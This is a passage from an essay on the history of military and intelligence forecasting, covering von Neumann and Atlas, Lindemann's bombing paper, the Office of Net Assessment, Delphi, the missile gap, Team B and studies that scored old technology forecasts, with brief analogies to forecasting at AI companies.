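The warhead forecast was excellent. In the spring of 1954, American tests in the Pacific proved the design for light thermonuclear bombs, six years before the date von Neumann and Teller had given. Atlas eventually carried a warhead that weighed a little over 1,600 pounds and had a yield of more than a megaton. The committee had expected a usable missile in six to eight years, and the first ones were ready in about five and a half. Augenstein had correctly predicted one before 1960, while Gardner had hoped for 1958.

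Atlas turned out to be accurate to well within one nautical mile, so it didn't need the allowance of two or three. The allowance still mattered in 1954 because it let the Air Force start building the missile before anyone knew how accurate the guidance would be.

Experts' predictions about these weapons could still be badly wrong. The first of the Pacific tests, on 1 March 1954, was nearly three times as powerful as predicted and contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

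Historians disagree about how much the thermonuclear forecast mattered. Edmund Beard argued in *Developing the ICBM* (1976) that it was a false issue, because ordinary atomic warheads were already getting lighter. The planned warhead's weight had indeed fallen from 8,000 to 3,000 pounds by the time Augenstein wrote his report. But the accuracy requirement was still 1,500 feet, and Gainor replies that only the much greater power of thermonuclear weapons justified relaxing it. He thinks the Air Force would not have started on Atlas in the mid-1950s without those weapons.

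Trust in von Neumann probably saved less time than the story suggests. The test of 1 March, less than three weeks before the order to proceed, would soon have given even officers who had never heard of him good reason to reconsider. But without the forecast, Gardner would have had to begin his review then. Instead, he already had a committee report and a spending plan, which may have saved several months to a year.

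Gardner resigned in 1956 and von Neumann died in February 1957, before Atlas had flown. By then the programme had a budget, a presidential priority and an organisation under Schriever, so it no longer depended on trust in the two men.

Soviet leaders relied on the eminent physicist Andrei Sakharov's estimate of the same quantity. He greatly overestimated how much a thermonuclear warhead would weigh, so engineers designed the R-7 missile to carry five tons. It flew successfully in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October, both before the first successful Atlas flight. But it was so large and awkward that the Soviet Union built only six launch pads for it. Sakharov's scientific reputation would not have helped a Soviet official much in judging whether this estimate was right.

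### Lindemann's estimate of bombing

The physicist Frederick Lindemann, who became Lord Cherwell in 1941, had been Winston Churchill's friend since the 1920s. According to the Centre for Scientific Archives, which catalogued his papers, he sent the prime minister personal notes, often with a draft order for Churchill to sign. On 30 March 1942 he sent Churchill a short paper on bombing German cities. Time.Graphics' *The Cherwell Memorandum* explains that British leaders were then arguing over whether to expand the bomber force or give more resources to the army and navy.

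Lindemann started from studies of German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns. They suggested that one ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. He expected each bomber to drop about 40 tons in its working life, and Britain planned to build about 10,000 by the middle of 1943. If half their bombs landed on built-up areas, the total would be

10,000 × 40 × ½ × (100 to 200) = 20 to 40 million people homeless

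About 22 million people lived in Germany's 58 largest towns. Lindemann concluded that most of them would lose their homes, and that this would break the spirit of the people.

The first part was a repeatable method, which Lindemann restated in *Estimation of bombing effect* (Cherwell, 1942). The second part was little more than an assertion, and the scientists Solly Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal, who studied Birmingham and Hull, had found no breakdown of morale in either city.

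Officials who favoured bombing welcomed the paper. Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, called the calculations "simple, clear and convincing" in a minute to Churchill of 6 April 1942, though he attached conditions about bomber production. An Air Ministry official had compared Lindemann's estimate of the bombs needed for decisive damage with a separate one by Arthur Tedder, a senior air commander. The differences were slight, and the official agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough, according to Baker's minute to Norman Bottomley of 2 April 1942.

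Henry Tizard, a scientist who had led the work on Britain's air defences before the war, repeated the calculation. He expected about 7,000 bombers and thought only a quarter of the bombs would land where the crews intended. Those two changes alone cut Lindemann's total from 200,000 tons to 70,000, and the number of homeless to between 7 and 14 million. A 1941 study of night photographs supported his doubts about accuracy. It had found that only about a third of the crews who thought they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

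In a minute of 20 April 1942, Tizard told Lindemann (Lord Cherwell) that the bombing policy could not be decisive before mid-1943. Lindemann replied by letter on 22 April that bombing on the scale of even Tizard's low figures would be catastrophic for Germany. Nobody had decided beforehand how much damage would justify the cost of the bombers, so Lindemann could accept a much lower estimate without changing his conclusion.

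The novelist and physicist C. P. Snow made the quarrel famous in *Science and Government* (1961). In his account, Tizard found the estimate five times too high, the naval scientist Patrick Blackett independently found it six times too high, and a postwar survey showed it had been ten times too high. Snow blamed Churchill's reliance on one scientific friend whom nobody else could effectively challenge.

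Other historians doubt that the paper was so decisive. The Air Ministry had ordered attacks on the morale of German civilians on 14 February, six weeks before the paper. On the night of 28 March, 234 aircraft attacked the old port of Lübeck, according to the Government of Canada's official history. Lindemann's paper came too late to have caused either. Charles Webster and Noble Frankland, the official historians of the bombing campaign, thought the paper mattered because it came from someone close to Churchill when the bomber force was in danger of losing resources.

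Tizard was also less opposed to bombing than readers of Snow might think. In his letter to Sinclair of the same date, he wrote that he did not disagree with the policy but that it could succeed only on a much larger scale. He disputed the forecast and the use of resources more than the morality of attacking civilians.

Lindemann's case for bombing rested on homelessness and morale, and his forecast was badly wrong. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that Allied bombing made about 7.5 million Germans homeless during the whole war and killed at least 305,000 civilians. It found that morale suffered but most people kept working. British bombers dropped more than 400,000 tons on German cities, well above the 250,000 that officials had considered enough, but Germany fought on until Allied armies occupied it. Some historians argue that the raids helped in other ways, such as by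 slowing arms production and drawing guns and fighter aircraft away from the front.

Lindemann's numbers reached the top quickly because Churchill trusted him, but that trust didn't create the support for them there. The air force wanted more bombers, and its leaders could use the paper's simple calculation in an argument they were already having. Tizard sent his objections to Lindemann and to a minister who had already praised the paper. Tizard's calculation was at least as good as Lindemann's and he had a strong record, but he had no friend who could overrule the air force.

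### Andrew Marshall's office

Von Neumann and Lindemann made forecasts that could be checked against later events. Andrew Marshall advised American defence secretaries for more than four decades, but outsiders still can't tell how often he was right.

The Office of Net Assessment began in 1973, when Henry Kissinger and the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, agreed to set it up, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank. It compared American military strength with that of the Soviet Union and later other rivals, looking for trends, weaknesses and opportunities. Andrew Marshall, who had studied nuclear strategy at RAND, ran it until he retired in 2015. He produced roughly 25 full assessments, mainly for the defence secretary, and the government has declassified only one, from 1992, according to The National Interest's *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*.

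The Washington Examiner's admiring *Obituary* (2019) suggests that Marshall probably influenced American military thinking more, and for longer, than any other official. His best-known success concerns the Soviet economy. Hudson Institute's *The Hidden Hand Behind American Foreign Policy* recounts his argument that military spending burdened that economy much more than the CIA admitted, and that time was therefore on America's side. In 1976 he proposed competing in areas where the United States had an advantage, such as quiet submarines and missile guidance. Harold Brown, who became defence secretary the next year, saw merit in his ideas.

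The Soviet Union did collapse in 1991, partly for economic reasons. But a forecast that a rival will eventually weaken has no deadline, so Marshall's admirers could still have called him right if the Soviet Union had lasted until 2010. Economists still disagree about the size of the military burden because Soviet prices didn't reflect real costs.

It is even harder to establish whether Marshall changed policy. *The Office of Net Assessment and U.S. Defense Policy*, a thesis based on documents and interviews with former officials, concludes that parts of the office's work "paralleled" important changes, including a nuclear targeting directive signed by President Carter. But if an office makes 100 recommendations over 42 years, and the government would have done 20 of those things anyway, the office's work will parallel 20 policies even if no defence secretary reads it.

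The same thesis contains better evidence that personal relationships mattered. The office had most influence under Donald Rumsfeld and Harold Brown, and least under Caspar Weinberger and William Cohen. Marshall ran it throughout, so differences between the secretaries probably explain much of the change. A defence secretary deciding whether to listen to Marshall had little to judge him by except his reputation and the opinions of people who knew him.

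Many of those people owed Marshall something. Defense News (2016) describes his large network of protégés and the 2015 biography that "canonized" his legend. Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts, who wrote the biography, had both worked for Marshall and led a think tank that received money from his office. Strategic Study India's *The Last Warrior* (2015) notes that they disclosed this and admitted they were not "disinterested observers". They may still be right about him, and former staff probably understand his work better than anyone, but outsiders can't compare their account with the assessments.

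Because its work was secret, the office also had little public evidence to defend itself with. In March 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it closed and reassigned its staff, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists* (2025). His spokesman said the department would rebuild it to match current priorities, as Bertuca reported in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* (2025). Senator Chuck Grassley, who had urged Hegseth to close the office, called it "wasteful and ineffective" in a statement quoted by The Independent. It had about a dozen staff and cost $10 million to $20 million a year, according to a New York Times report quoted in Joe.My.God.'s *Hegseth Shutters Pentagon Office On Future Wars*. The Pentagon later restored the office with a smaller budget, according to the encyclopedia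 entry *Office of Net Assessment*.

These forecasts could have been scored even though they were secret, as an AI company's can be. At ten dated predictions a year, an auditor with security clearance would have had more than 400 to score by 2015.

### Failures that few people commemorate

Published accounts of defence forecasting describe more successes than failures. The official reprint of von Kármán's work is titled *Prophecy Fulfilled*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward New Horizons* praises his committee for "uncannily" foreseeing that intercontinental missiles were feasible, although von Kármán had expected the missiles to have wings. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *New World Vistas*, the Air Force's leaders commissioned another long-range study in 1994 and asked for it in time for the fiftieth anniversary of von Kármán's.

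Von Kármán's group also promoted the nuclear-powered aircraft. The United States spent about a billion dollars on the project before President Kennedy cancelled it in 1961. An adviser's bad forecast often ends this way. The project shrinks and then stops, and no dramatic event prompts anyone to look up who recommended it.

Hindsight can also make a forecast look worse than it was. In December 1945, the same month that Arnold received *Toward New Horizons*, Vannevar Bush told a Senate committee that an accurate missile with a range of 3,000 miles would be impossible for many years. Bush had led American military research during the war and had as much standing as any scientist in Washington. After Sputnik, critics quoted him as a warning against listening to complacent experts. But the first Atlas missiles went on duty almost fourteen years after he spoke, so he was arguably right about the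 timing. In *USAF's Ballistic Missiles*, an official history from 1964, Schwiebert warned against judging such decisions by what people learned later.

Unlike most such failures, Lindemann's became famous. The public knew little about his paper until 1961, when Snow, a popular novelist who admired Tizard, published a book about the dispute.

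## Defence forecasts that rested on formal methods

American defence planners knew the risks of relying on a few eminent advisers, and from about 1950 they tried methods meant to make forecasts depend less on any one person. In *Delphi*, Norman Dalkey of RAND described the "Advice Community" of consultants and in-house advisers who supply governments and companies with predictions. He thought a group of experts could do better if someone controlled how its members influenced each other.

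### Seven experts and the bomb

In the early 1950s Dalkey and the mathematician Olaf Helmer asked seven experts to think like a Soviet war planner and estimate how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs would cripple American arms production. The experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*.

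The experts answered a series of questionnaires separately instead of debating the question in a room. Between rounds, the organisers passed on data that someone had asked for and considerations that someone had raised, without naming anyone, and each expert could then revise their answers. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) wrote that the aim was to obtain the most reliable consensus that a group of experts could offer. Anonymity was meant to stop the most senior or talkative member from winning by force of personality, a familiar problem with expert panels. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later used the Delphi method to rank research questions about AI forecasting.

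The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and the last from 167 to 360, so the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2.

This looks like progress, but nobody could check whether 167 to 360 was right, and a group can converge without learning anything. Later Delphi exercises usually send everyone the group's median. In the experiments on advice described earlier, people moved on average 39% of the way towards someone else's estimate. Suppose a group starts with estimates spread evenly, in ratio terms, between 50 and 5,000, with a median of 500. If everyone closes 39% of the gap to the median in each of four revisions, the spread shrinks to

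0.61⁴ ≈ 14%

of its original width, again in ratio terms. All the estimates then lie between about 360 and 690. They would end up there if the right answer were 500, and they would also end up there if it were 3,000.

RAND tested the Delphi method on questions with known answers. Dalkey reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* (1968) that estimates converged mostly between the first and second rounds, and that accuracy tended to improve over successive rounds. He found in *The Delphi Method* (1969) that anonymous feedback made a group's estimates more accurate more often than not, while face-to-face discussion more often made them less accurate. This is decent evidence for anonymity, but the participants were answering factual questions that an almanac could settle. A group whose members together know many facts relevant to such questions may not know as much about a future war.

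The bomb estimate doesn't seem to have changed any target list or budget. It was made to test a method. The United States tested a thermonuclear device in 1952, which soon made a count of Hiroshima-sized bombs much less useful.

### Delphi after the first experiment

In 1964 RAND published a much larger Delphi study, with forecasts up to fifty years ahead on subjects including automation, space travel and future weapons. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, could check 61 of them and counted 10 or 11 as successes (the published totals differ). A forecast counted as a success only if the event happened reasonably close to the predicted date.

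Some of the forecasts were hard to score because the questionnaire, which carefully controlled how the experts influenced each other, didn't require them to state their predictions precisely. The experts predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a "lightweight, rocket-type personnel armament", but the bazooka, which fits that description, had been in service since 1942. They also expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that this could be true of different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands of people or billions.

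RAND itself published the harshest criticism of Delphi. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974) concluded that the conventional method was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that it should be used at most as an informal exercise until experiments established its principles.

Between November 1970 and April 1971, the CIA used the Delphi method to have its employees score how much priority the Soviet Union would give to improving various strategic forces over the next 5 to 15 years. CIA's *A Delphi Examination of Future Soviet Strategic Military Objectives* explains that the scores were an input to later forecasts of Soviet weapons. The results therefore entered an official forecasting process, but they were several steps removed from anyone who controlled a budget.

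The Defense Department seems to have used the Delphi method less than industry did. In *The Use of the Delphi Method Within the Defense Department*, a mid-1970s study, Air Force major Eisbernd found little evidence of it there, which he thought odd for a department that had pioneered other planning techniques. He used only unclassified material from one library, so he would have missed any secret exercises. Still, his finding is surprising because the Air Force had paid for much of the research on Delphi.

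### Ralph Lenz's curves

Ralph Lenz, an engineer at the Air Force's aircraft development centre in Ohio, wanted forecasts that relied less on opinion. His 1962 report, *Technological Forecasting*, described ways to extend measured trends, such as the top speed of aircraft, into the future. If performance doubles at regular intervals, the forecaster can use the same formula that METR's readers now apply to the length of tasks AI can complete.

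Lenz also looked for trends that lead other trends. Combat aircraft reached each new speed first, and transport aircraft followed roughly a decade later, so a planner could forecast transport speeds from those of combat aircraft already flying, without asking for anyone's opinion.

The method is repeatable, and its failures are easy to see. The first American fighter able to fly faster than sound in level flight entered service in 1954. A ten-year lag between fighters and airliners would have put supersonic airliners in service around 1964, but Concorde carried its first paying passengers in 1976, and most airlines never bought it. Engineers could build a supersonic airliner, but the lag had also depended on airlines being willing to pay for each increase in speed, and fuel costs and sonic booms put them off.

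Eisbernd warned that the forecaster needs considerable judgement to choose the equation, and that the assumption of continuity gets weaker the further the curve extends. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, plotted direct-fire weapons from medieval bowmen to modern tanks, using a measure based on the energy they can direct at a target relative to their weight. The measure doubled about every 60 years until the 1830s and about every 15 years after that, so extending the earlier trend would have underestimated later growth.

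Extending the old line from 1830 to 1890 would have predicted one doubling. Kott's newer line shows four, so the forecast would have been too low by a factor of eight. Kott could see the break because he had almost two centuries of data after it. A forecaster in 1840 would have been in much the same position as people looking at the pretraining loss record that OpenAI published in November 2026, which has only a few months of data after the break.

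No well-known aircraft programme exists because of Lenz's curves. Planners can use a curve to estimate how fast transports will probably fly by a given year, but someone still has to propose an aircraft and find the money for it.

### Project Forecast

In March 1963 the Air Force's civilian head, Eugene Zuckert, and its chief of staff, General Curtis LeMay, ordered a study of the technology the service would need over the next decade or so. They gave it to General Schriever, who had run the Atlas programme and by then commanded the organisation that developed the Air Force's weapons.

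Project Forecast took about a year and drew on roughly 500 people from the armed services, other government agencies, universities and companies. Some panels studied technologies such as materials and propulsion. Others started from military missions, likely threats or costs, and Schriever's staff then combined the results. The project was more like a very large committee than a Delphi study, because people met, argued and knew who held which view. But its structure forced technical enthusiasts to deal with colleagues who asked what a technology was for and what it would cost.

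Accounts of the project usually credit it with promoting the high-bypass turbofan and composites reinforced with boron fibre. A high-bypass turbofan is a jet engine that sends most of its air around the core, so it burns less fuel for the same thrust. It made the huge C-5 transport practical. The C-5 first flew in 1968, and most large airliners now use engines of the same general type. The tails of the F-14 and F-15 fighters used boron composites, which are very stiff for their weight.

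These were good forecasts and they reached programmes, but it is harder to say how much the study caused. The Air Force was already looking at larger transports before the study began, and engine companies were already working on turbofans. The C-5 also ran about $2 billion over its expected cost, so having a panel on costs didn't guarantee a good cost forecast, or at least not one that survived the contract negotiations.

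Schriever's position probably did more than the panels to get the study's recommendations adopted. He signed the study and also controlled many of the laboratories and development offices that would act on it, so he could start carrying it out himself. Von Kármán had needed Arnold to stay in office long enough to carry out his advice. The two men who had ordered Schriever's study could also defend its recommendations in the budget.

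### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States. American intelligence agencies then used a formal process to forecast how many it would deploy. Staff drafted a joint estimate, the agencies argued over it, and any agency that still disagreed could record its dissent in a footnote. Sherman Kent's board, whose members had interpreted "serious possibility" very differently in 1951, was in charge of the process.

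The declassified estimates can be set beside what the Soviet Union had.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers | Dissent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 1958 | 100 possible in 1960, 500 in 1961 or 1962 | |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 | |
| August 1960 | 150 by mid-1961 (CIA) | Air Force 200; Army and Navy 50 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 now | Air Force about 120; Army and Navy no more than a few |
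| September 1961 | 10 to 25 now | Air Force about 50 |
| Actual, 1961 | 4 launch pads at a northern base, and 2 at the test range | |

The 1958 figures described what Soviet industry could build, but readers, including some senior officials, took them as a production forecast. Reaching those figures would have required Soviet leaders to order hundreds of their first missile, the enormous R-7, when they were already developing a more practical one. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about Soviet missile production.

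The services' forecasts closely matched their interests. The Air Force, which would get the money for American bombers and land-based missiles, gave the highest numbers. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest. Their numbers were also the closest to the truth, so a self-interested forecast can be right. A reader who discounted every interested party would have been left with the CIA's less accurate estimate of 150.

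The footnotes were more useful than the main text. In August 1960 the president could see estimates of 50, 150 and 200 and know that the experts had no firm basis for any of them. If the agencies had compromised on a single figure, as Kent's colleagues once compromised on a phrase, he would not have had that warning.

**Looking and finding nothing.** U-2 spy planes flew over parts of the Soviet Union until May 1960. They photographed the missile test range but found no bases with missiles in service. Many analysts explained this by the limited coverage, which was reasonable up to a point. Suppose planes had covered 30% of the places where a base might be, and the bases were scattered without regard to the flight paths. The chance of missing all of them would be

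0.7ⁿ

where *n* is the number of bases. With two bases that is 49%, so finding nothing would mean little. With 15 bases it is about 0.5%. The photographs couldn't show that there were no missiles, but they were strong evidence against a large force already in place. (They were weaker evidence about 1961, since the Soviet Union might have built quickly, and it might have hidden some bases.)

American reconnaissance satellites began returning film in August 1960, and by the summer of 1961 they had photographed most of the suspected Soviet launch areas. The photographs and reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, suggested that there were fewer missile launchers than US intelligence agencies had estimated. In September the agencies cut their estimate to 10 to 25 launchers, though the Air Force's intelligence chief still put the number at about 50.

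By then the mistaken forecast had affected the defence budget. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and in March 1961 he asked Congress to fund more missile submarines and double the production capacity for Minuteman, the successor to Atlas. He had other reasons, including a wish for forces that could survive a surprise attack. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, long after its government knew that the gap had been in America's favour. President Eisenhower, who had seen the U-2 photographs and distrusted the high estimates, had resisted pressure to build faster.

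### Team B

The agencies made the opposite mistake later in the 1960s, when they underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. By the mid-1970s, critics thought the CIA had become too relaxed about the Soviet threat. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders, pressed for a rival assessment. One CIA director rejected the idea, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, accepted it in 1976.

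Three outside panels received the same secret evidence as the CIA's analysts, who became known as Team A. Two panels studied the technical subjects of Soviet air defences and missile accuracy. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives, and "Team B" usually refers to this panel.

The organisers chose the panel's members because they already took a darker view of Soviet intentions than the official estimates did. The panel reported that the CIA had underestimated the threat. It fairly pointed out that analysts who count weapons may assume an adversary thinks as they do. But it reasoned in a way that could make almost any evidence seem alarming. For example, it had no evidence that the Soviet Union had a working way to find submarines without listening for them, but suggested that it might have deployed one anyway.

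This reverses the U-2 calculation. If a search finds nothing but would probably have found the thing if it existed, the analyst should lower the estimate. If the analyst raises the estimate or leaves it unchanged, no search can ever lower it.

Most of the report concerned intentions and can't be scored. One exception was the panel's forecast that the Soviet Union might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. It had about 235. The panel on missile accuracy also pushed the official estimates in the wrong direction, since the CIA decided in the 1980s that it had overestimated the accuracy of an important Soviet missile. An internal CIA review in 1989 found that the official estimates from 1974 to 1986, including those Team B had attacked as too low, had regularly overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its strategic forces.

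A rival panel can correct a bias only if its members might conclude either way. The Senate's intelligence committee complained in 1978 that Team B represented only one part of the range of opinion. Bush could have appointed a second panel of people who thought the CIA too pessimistic, and asked all the teams for dated predictions, such as how many Backfire bombers there would be in 1980. Likewise, if an AI company sets up an internal team to challenge its forecasts and picks only people who expect slow progress, or only people who expect disaster, it can predict what the team will conclude.

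Team B was still influential. The CIA's own estimate that year was more pessimistic than earlier ones, though its analysts may have been moving towards that view anyway. Team B's conclusions leaked to newspapers within weeks, and several members or their allies took posts under Ronald Reagan, who greatly increased defence spending. The exercise was meant to test the evidence, but the members' connections did more to spread the argument than the comparison between the teams did.

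### Scoring the old forecasts

A few researchers have collected large numbers of ordinary defence forecasts and checked whether they came true. Famous cases are a poor guide to how often that happens, because people remember the extremes.

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) assessed 81 statements about ground warfare technology, taken from five publications from 1991 to 2000 that described the warfare of about 2020. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the statements in their own fields. A forecast counted as true if anyone in any country had built and qualified the system, offered it for sale, or used it, even experimentally. The scientists could give partial credit, and Kott and Perconti settled disagreements by favouring the prevailing view and the most knowledgeable experts.

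The forecasts scored 0.76 on average. Those about sensors, computing, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Kott later summarised this and similar research as showing that long-range military technology forecasts are right about 70–80% of the time, which is true under generous scoring rules. The five publications included a novel by an Army intelligence officer. The researchers left out statements that were too vague to assess. They also changed statements that something was possible if research went well into plain predictions that it would happen, so nobody can tell whether the authors' confidence was justified.

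Some of the forecasts were easy. One predicted that a tank munition would be laser-guided, but Soviet tanks had been able to fire laser-guided missiles since the 1980s. Judging how much skill a score of 0.76 represents requires a comparison, such as what an ordinary officer would have guessed in 1995.

Kott and Perconti acknowledge a more serious limit in that they didn't count technologies the forecasters failed to predict. If about 62 of the 81 forecasts came true, but another 60 important technologies appeared that none of the five publications mentioned, the forecasters would have foreseen only about half of what arrived, and the half they missed may be the dangerous one for a defence planner. Both researchers also held senior posts at the Army Research Laboratory, which depends on the argument that long-range research is worth funding, though they published all their statements for others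 to check.

The Defense Department paid for a stricter test of technology forecasts. In the first study, the Tauri Group, which later became part of Bryce, checked 310 forecasts. Carie Mullins led an extension in 2012. According to New Space Economy, her team reviewed 300 documents, found 2,092 forecasts specific enough to assess, and verified what had happened for 1,055 of them.

These studies counted a forecast as successful only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time span, on either side of the predicted date. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2000, that means between 1997 and 2003. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reported the first study's results. Of nine features of a forecast, only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts from numerical methods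 succeeded more often than those from qualitative ones. About 38% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, compared with 14% at longer horizons.

| | First Pentagon study | Mullins, 2018 | Kott and Perconti |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts checked | 310 | 435 | 81 |
| Horizon | Short to long | 10 years or more | 20 to 30 years |
| What counted as right | Event close to the predicted date | Event close to the predicted date | System exists by about 2020 |
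| Share right | About 38% up to 10 years, 14% beyond | 35% | 76% |

Different scoring rules probably explain much of the gap between 14% and 76%. If a 1996 forecast said that armed robots would exist by 2020 and they appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti's assessors would call it entirely true, while the Pentagon's would call it a failure because the robots arrived 15 years early. The first rule might be enough for a planner deciding which research to fund, but a planner who must have a defence ready on time needs the second.

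Fye's team also found that forecasts drawn from experts most often came true eventually, while numerical methods were better at predicting the date. An AI company might therefore ask its specialists which dangerous abilities to expect and use trends to estimate when they will appear.

Mullins's 2018 study was for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, not the Pentagon, and covered economics, population and energy as well as technology. The ranking of methods was similar, with success rates of 48% for forecasts from numerical trends, 38% for those from models and 16% for those from experts. But almost all the expert forecasts came from a single document, RAND's 1964 Delphi study, so their low success rate may reflect that group of experts and the questions it chose rather than the method. All the forecasts were for at least ten years ahead, and beyond that point the time horizon made little difference,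 with success rates between 33% and 36% at each range.

Judged by the same basic rule, technology forecasts in this later sample succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 14% for the long-range forecasts in the first study. The grantmaker had picked documents it considered rigorous, which may account for the difference. The choice of documents seems to affect the result about as much as anything the researchers measured.

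Muehlhauser, who commissioned the 2018 study, found it hard to learn much from it or the other studies. The old forecasters rarely gave probabilities, nobody assigned methods to them at random, and he wasn't convinced by the random guesses the researchers used as a baseline. The studies do support preferring measured trends to unaided opinion when the date matters, but they don't give a success rate that anyone should apply to a new forecast.

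### Which methods reached a budget

| Forecast or method | How accurate | What it reached | Who backed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First Delphi experiment | Unknown | No known decision | RAND researchers |
| Lenz's trend curves | Mixed | General planning | An Air Force engineering centre |
| Project Forecast | Good on engines and materials | The C-5 and materials research | Air Force secretary, chief of staff and Schriever |
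| Missile estimates | Far too high | More American missiles | Air Force, then Kennedy |
| Team B | Too high where anyone can check | Gloomier estimates, and perhaps the 1980s build-up | The president's advisory board and Bush |

The forecasts that influenced budgets all had powerful sponsors, and they include both the best and the worst in the table. Delphi and the trend curves were the easiest methods to repeat but were used least. Five cases can't prove that a sponsor is necessary, particularly since a method that shaped dozens of small budget decisions would leave little trace. But they do suggest that formality alone doesn't attract a sponsor.

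*Preventing Technology Surprise* (National Academies, 2026) describes a committee's review of how the US Army studies the future. The committee found many methods in use, but almost none produced anything precise enough for the Army's scientists to work with. It also found no substantive evidence that the people imagining the Army of 2040 were connected to the people running its research.

One programme develops concepts for 2040, mostly at the secret level, and the wider research staff can't easily get its reports. Another brings in scientists but takes its scenarios mainly from senior commanders. A third, the Mad Scientist Initiative, works in public with universities and companies and publishes its findings on a blog and a podcast. The committee admired the initiative but noted that the Army had no route for turning its ideas into projects.
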